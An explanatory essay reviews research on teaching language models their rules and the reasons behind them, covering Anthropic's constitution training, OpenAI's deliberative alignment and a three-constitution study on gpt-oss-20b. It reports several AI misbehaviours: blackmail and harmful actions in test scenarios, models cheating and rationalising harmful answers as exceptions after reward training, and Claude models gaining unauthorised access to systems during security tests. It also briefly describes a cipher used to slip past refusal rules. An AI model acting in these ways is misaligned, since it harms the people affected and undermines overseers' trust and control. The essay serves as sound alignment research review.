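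The two experiments used different documents and different training afterwards. Anthropic's documents drew on a detailed constitution, while OpenAI used another group's collection of invented scenarios. OpenAI also left out safety training that might have strengthened the effect. Its result is therefore a reason for caution about how far such training transfers, but it isn't a failed replication of Anthropic's method.

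OpenAI also trained models on documents about bad AIs, and this sometimes improved their conduct too. OpenAI suggests that documents about either good or bad AIs may make questions about AI behaviour more prominent to the model, which then learns good conduct more easily from later training. Anthropic could check whether this effect contributed to its own results by training a model on equally detailed documents about an AI that violates the constitution.

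### Teaching a model the text of its rules

Training models to reason from written principles predates Anthropic's study. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes such a method, used for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI contrasts this method with others, such as Constitutional AI, in which the model had to infer the rules from examples.

In deliberative alignment, developers start with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. They give it the safety rules relevant to a request and have it write its reasoning and an answer. A second model, also given the rules, filters the results. The developers then delete the rules from the prompts and train the model to produce the remaining reasoning and answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with a reward model that is given the rules, to improve its reasoning.

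In one example, someone uses a simple cipher to ask how a pornographic website can take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, notices that the cipher is an attempt to get around that rule, and refuses.

The finished o1 model was better than GPT-4o and two rival companies' models at resisting such tricks and at answering harmless requests that sounded dangerous. OpenAI also reported that the training carried over well to unfamiliar safety problems. But the models differed in more than their safety training. Unlike GPT-4o, o1 could reason at length before answering, which might have helped it even with ordinary safety training. To measure the effect of teaching the rules, OpenAI would need to compare two reasoning models that differ only in whether their training included the rules.

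The method also teaches rules more than the reasons for them. A model can reason correctly from "don't help people evade the police" without any explanation of why the rule is worth following. Such reasoning is more like applying a statute than like the advice in Anthropic's experiments, which is meant to explain what is at stake.

Later researchers adapted the approach. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes several projects that paired harmful requests with detailed reasoning and clear refusals for models to imitate. One study in the survey compared different kinds of training data and found that simple reasoning made models about as safe as the alternatives. If that is right, a model may not need elaborate ethical arguments to learn when to refuse, although refusing a harmful request is easier than handling an unfamiliar dilemma.

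In other versions, a stronger model writes the reasoning for a weaker one to imitate. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that larger teacher models produced safer responses to imitate. The benefit of training on reasons may therefore depend partly on who writes them, so an expert's hurried explanation may not work as well as a capable model's.

### The same rules with different reasons

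*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, November 2026) comes closer to varying the reasons alone. The researchers wrote three constitutions for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. All three had the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The last two were easy to measure because the model had neither preference beforehand.

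The first constitution gave no reasons for the rules. The second said the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. For example, it said the model should avoid harm because other countries won't adopt American AI that they consider dangerous. The researchers taught each constitution through documents, then examples, then reinforcement learning.

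After training, all three models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company. The researchers then asked the models to explain their choices. The model with assigned rules said it had recommended IBM over the Japanese company Fujitsu "because the constitution says so." The model with the patriotic constitution said that choosing IBM would keep the business's technology under American control. The model without reasons cited IBM's ties to the American technology industry, and it cited taste when explaining its choice of cheese.

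The models thus explained their behaviour using the reasons they had learned. This was partly because they were trained to do so directly. Reinforcement learning for the second and third models included questions about why they behaved as they did, and a judge rewarded answers that matched their constitution. The models' behaviour differed much less than their explanations. No constitution was consistently better than the others across tests of honesty, cheating and harmful behaviour.

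So a developer can't assume that a model acts for the reasons it gives. The model's explanations resemble those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, except that here the researchers know where the explanations came from because they supplied them.

A better way to find out whether the reasons affect decisions would be to tell both models that a factory in Wisconsin now makes Appenzeller, then ask them to choose again. Under the patriotic constitution, the model should think better of a foreign cheese if its production moved to Wisconsin. Under the constitution with assigned rules, such facts should make no difference. The new choices would show whether the models apply their different reasons or only repeat them.

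One test resembled Anthropic's blackmail and sabotage stories. After the full training, the model with assigned rules took harmful actions in 9.6% of cases, the one without reasons in 6.5% and the patriotic one in 3.7%. The original gpt-oss-20b did so in 2.4%. None of the four models blackmailed anyone. The researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so chance differences in training, rather than any benefit from deeper reasons, could explain the order of the three trained models. The original model also had little room to improve.

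The study doesn't contradict Anthropic's findings, since loyalty to America is an odd reason to avoid harm and a model might learn more from reasons that fit the rule better. Even the constitution without reasons explained in some detail that its harm rule depends on the effect of an answer, not on how the user words the request. Khursheed and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them. That experiment shares several authors with *Teaching Claude Why*, so it isn't independent confirmation.

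### When later training rewards breaking the rules

Khursheed and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward the models for breaking their rules. In one experiment, they rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

After 60 steps of training, the original gpt-oss-20b went from answering 8% of such requests harmfully to 82%. The models with constitutions reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the original. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on other requests slowed the change, but harmful answers still reached 65%. A model that had learned a constitution without the harm rule became harmful about as slowly, so the slower change didn't come from that rule.

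The models still recalled their rules, but before 92% of their harmful answers they argued that the rules didn't apply. One reasoned that a shiv, a makeshift knife, is "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers and often treated the request as an ordinary problem to solve. The reasons in the constitutions didn't change how often the models made such excuses.

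A drawback of teaching a model to reason about principles is that it can use the same skill to look for exceptions. Its arguments for an exception could still be useful to a developer, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning might notice them.

Some of the good conduct from the training also survived when researchers rewarded cheating, especially in situations unlike the rewarded ones. In a second experiment, the models with constitutions learned to cheat on programming tasks when rewarded for it. But on written tasks with easily exploited scoring, they cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training.

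### How far the results carry over

Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has applied their methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Later Claude models have still behaved badly in unfamiliar situations. In the summer of 2026, some gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, which ran with safeguards against hacking switched off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

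Claude showed the same two failings when it talked itself into blackmailing Kyle. The incidents show that near-zero misconduct on the original tests poorly predicted how later models would act elsewhere. They don't show that teaching reasons is useless, because the models might have behaved worse without it.

Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside the company's models, is also cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment about a broad range of training rather than a measurement of the advice data or the constitution documents. It still matters because it comes from the company that reported the most encouraging results.

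No one outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the comparison between demonstrations with more and less reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their results may depend on Anthropic's own models, constitution and training methods. Khursheed and colleagues used another company's model, but one of the three researchers works at Anthropic, and Anthropic supported the research.

OpenAI took a different approach to transfer, and reported in 2026 that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations improved its conduct on several other tests. Outside researchers Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results in *Beneficial Trait RL* with gpt-oss-20b, using their own training data because OpenAI's is not public. The improvement carried over to subjects that weren't in the training, and the model also better resisted instructions to play a harmful character.

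Rewarding good conduct can therefore carry over to other situations, though no comparison showed that reasons were necessary. The effect was much weaker in the other models Samyani and Jozdien tried. They suspect that their examples weren't good enough to teach those models much, or that the newer models had less room to improve.
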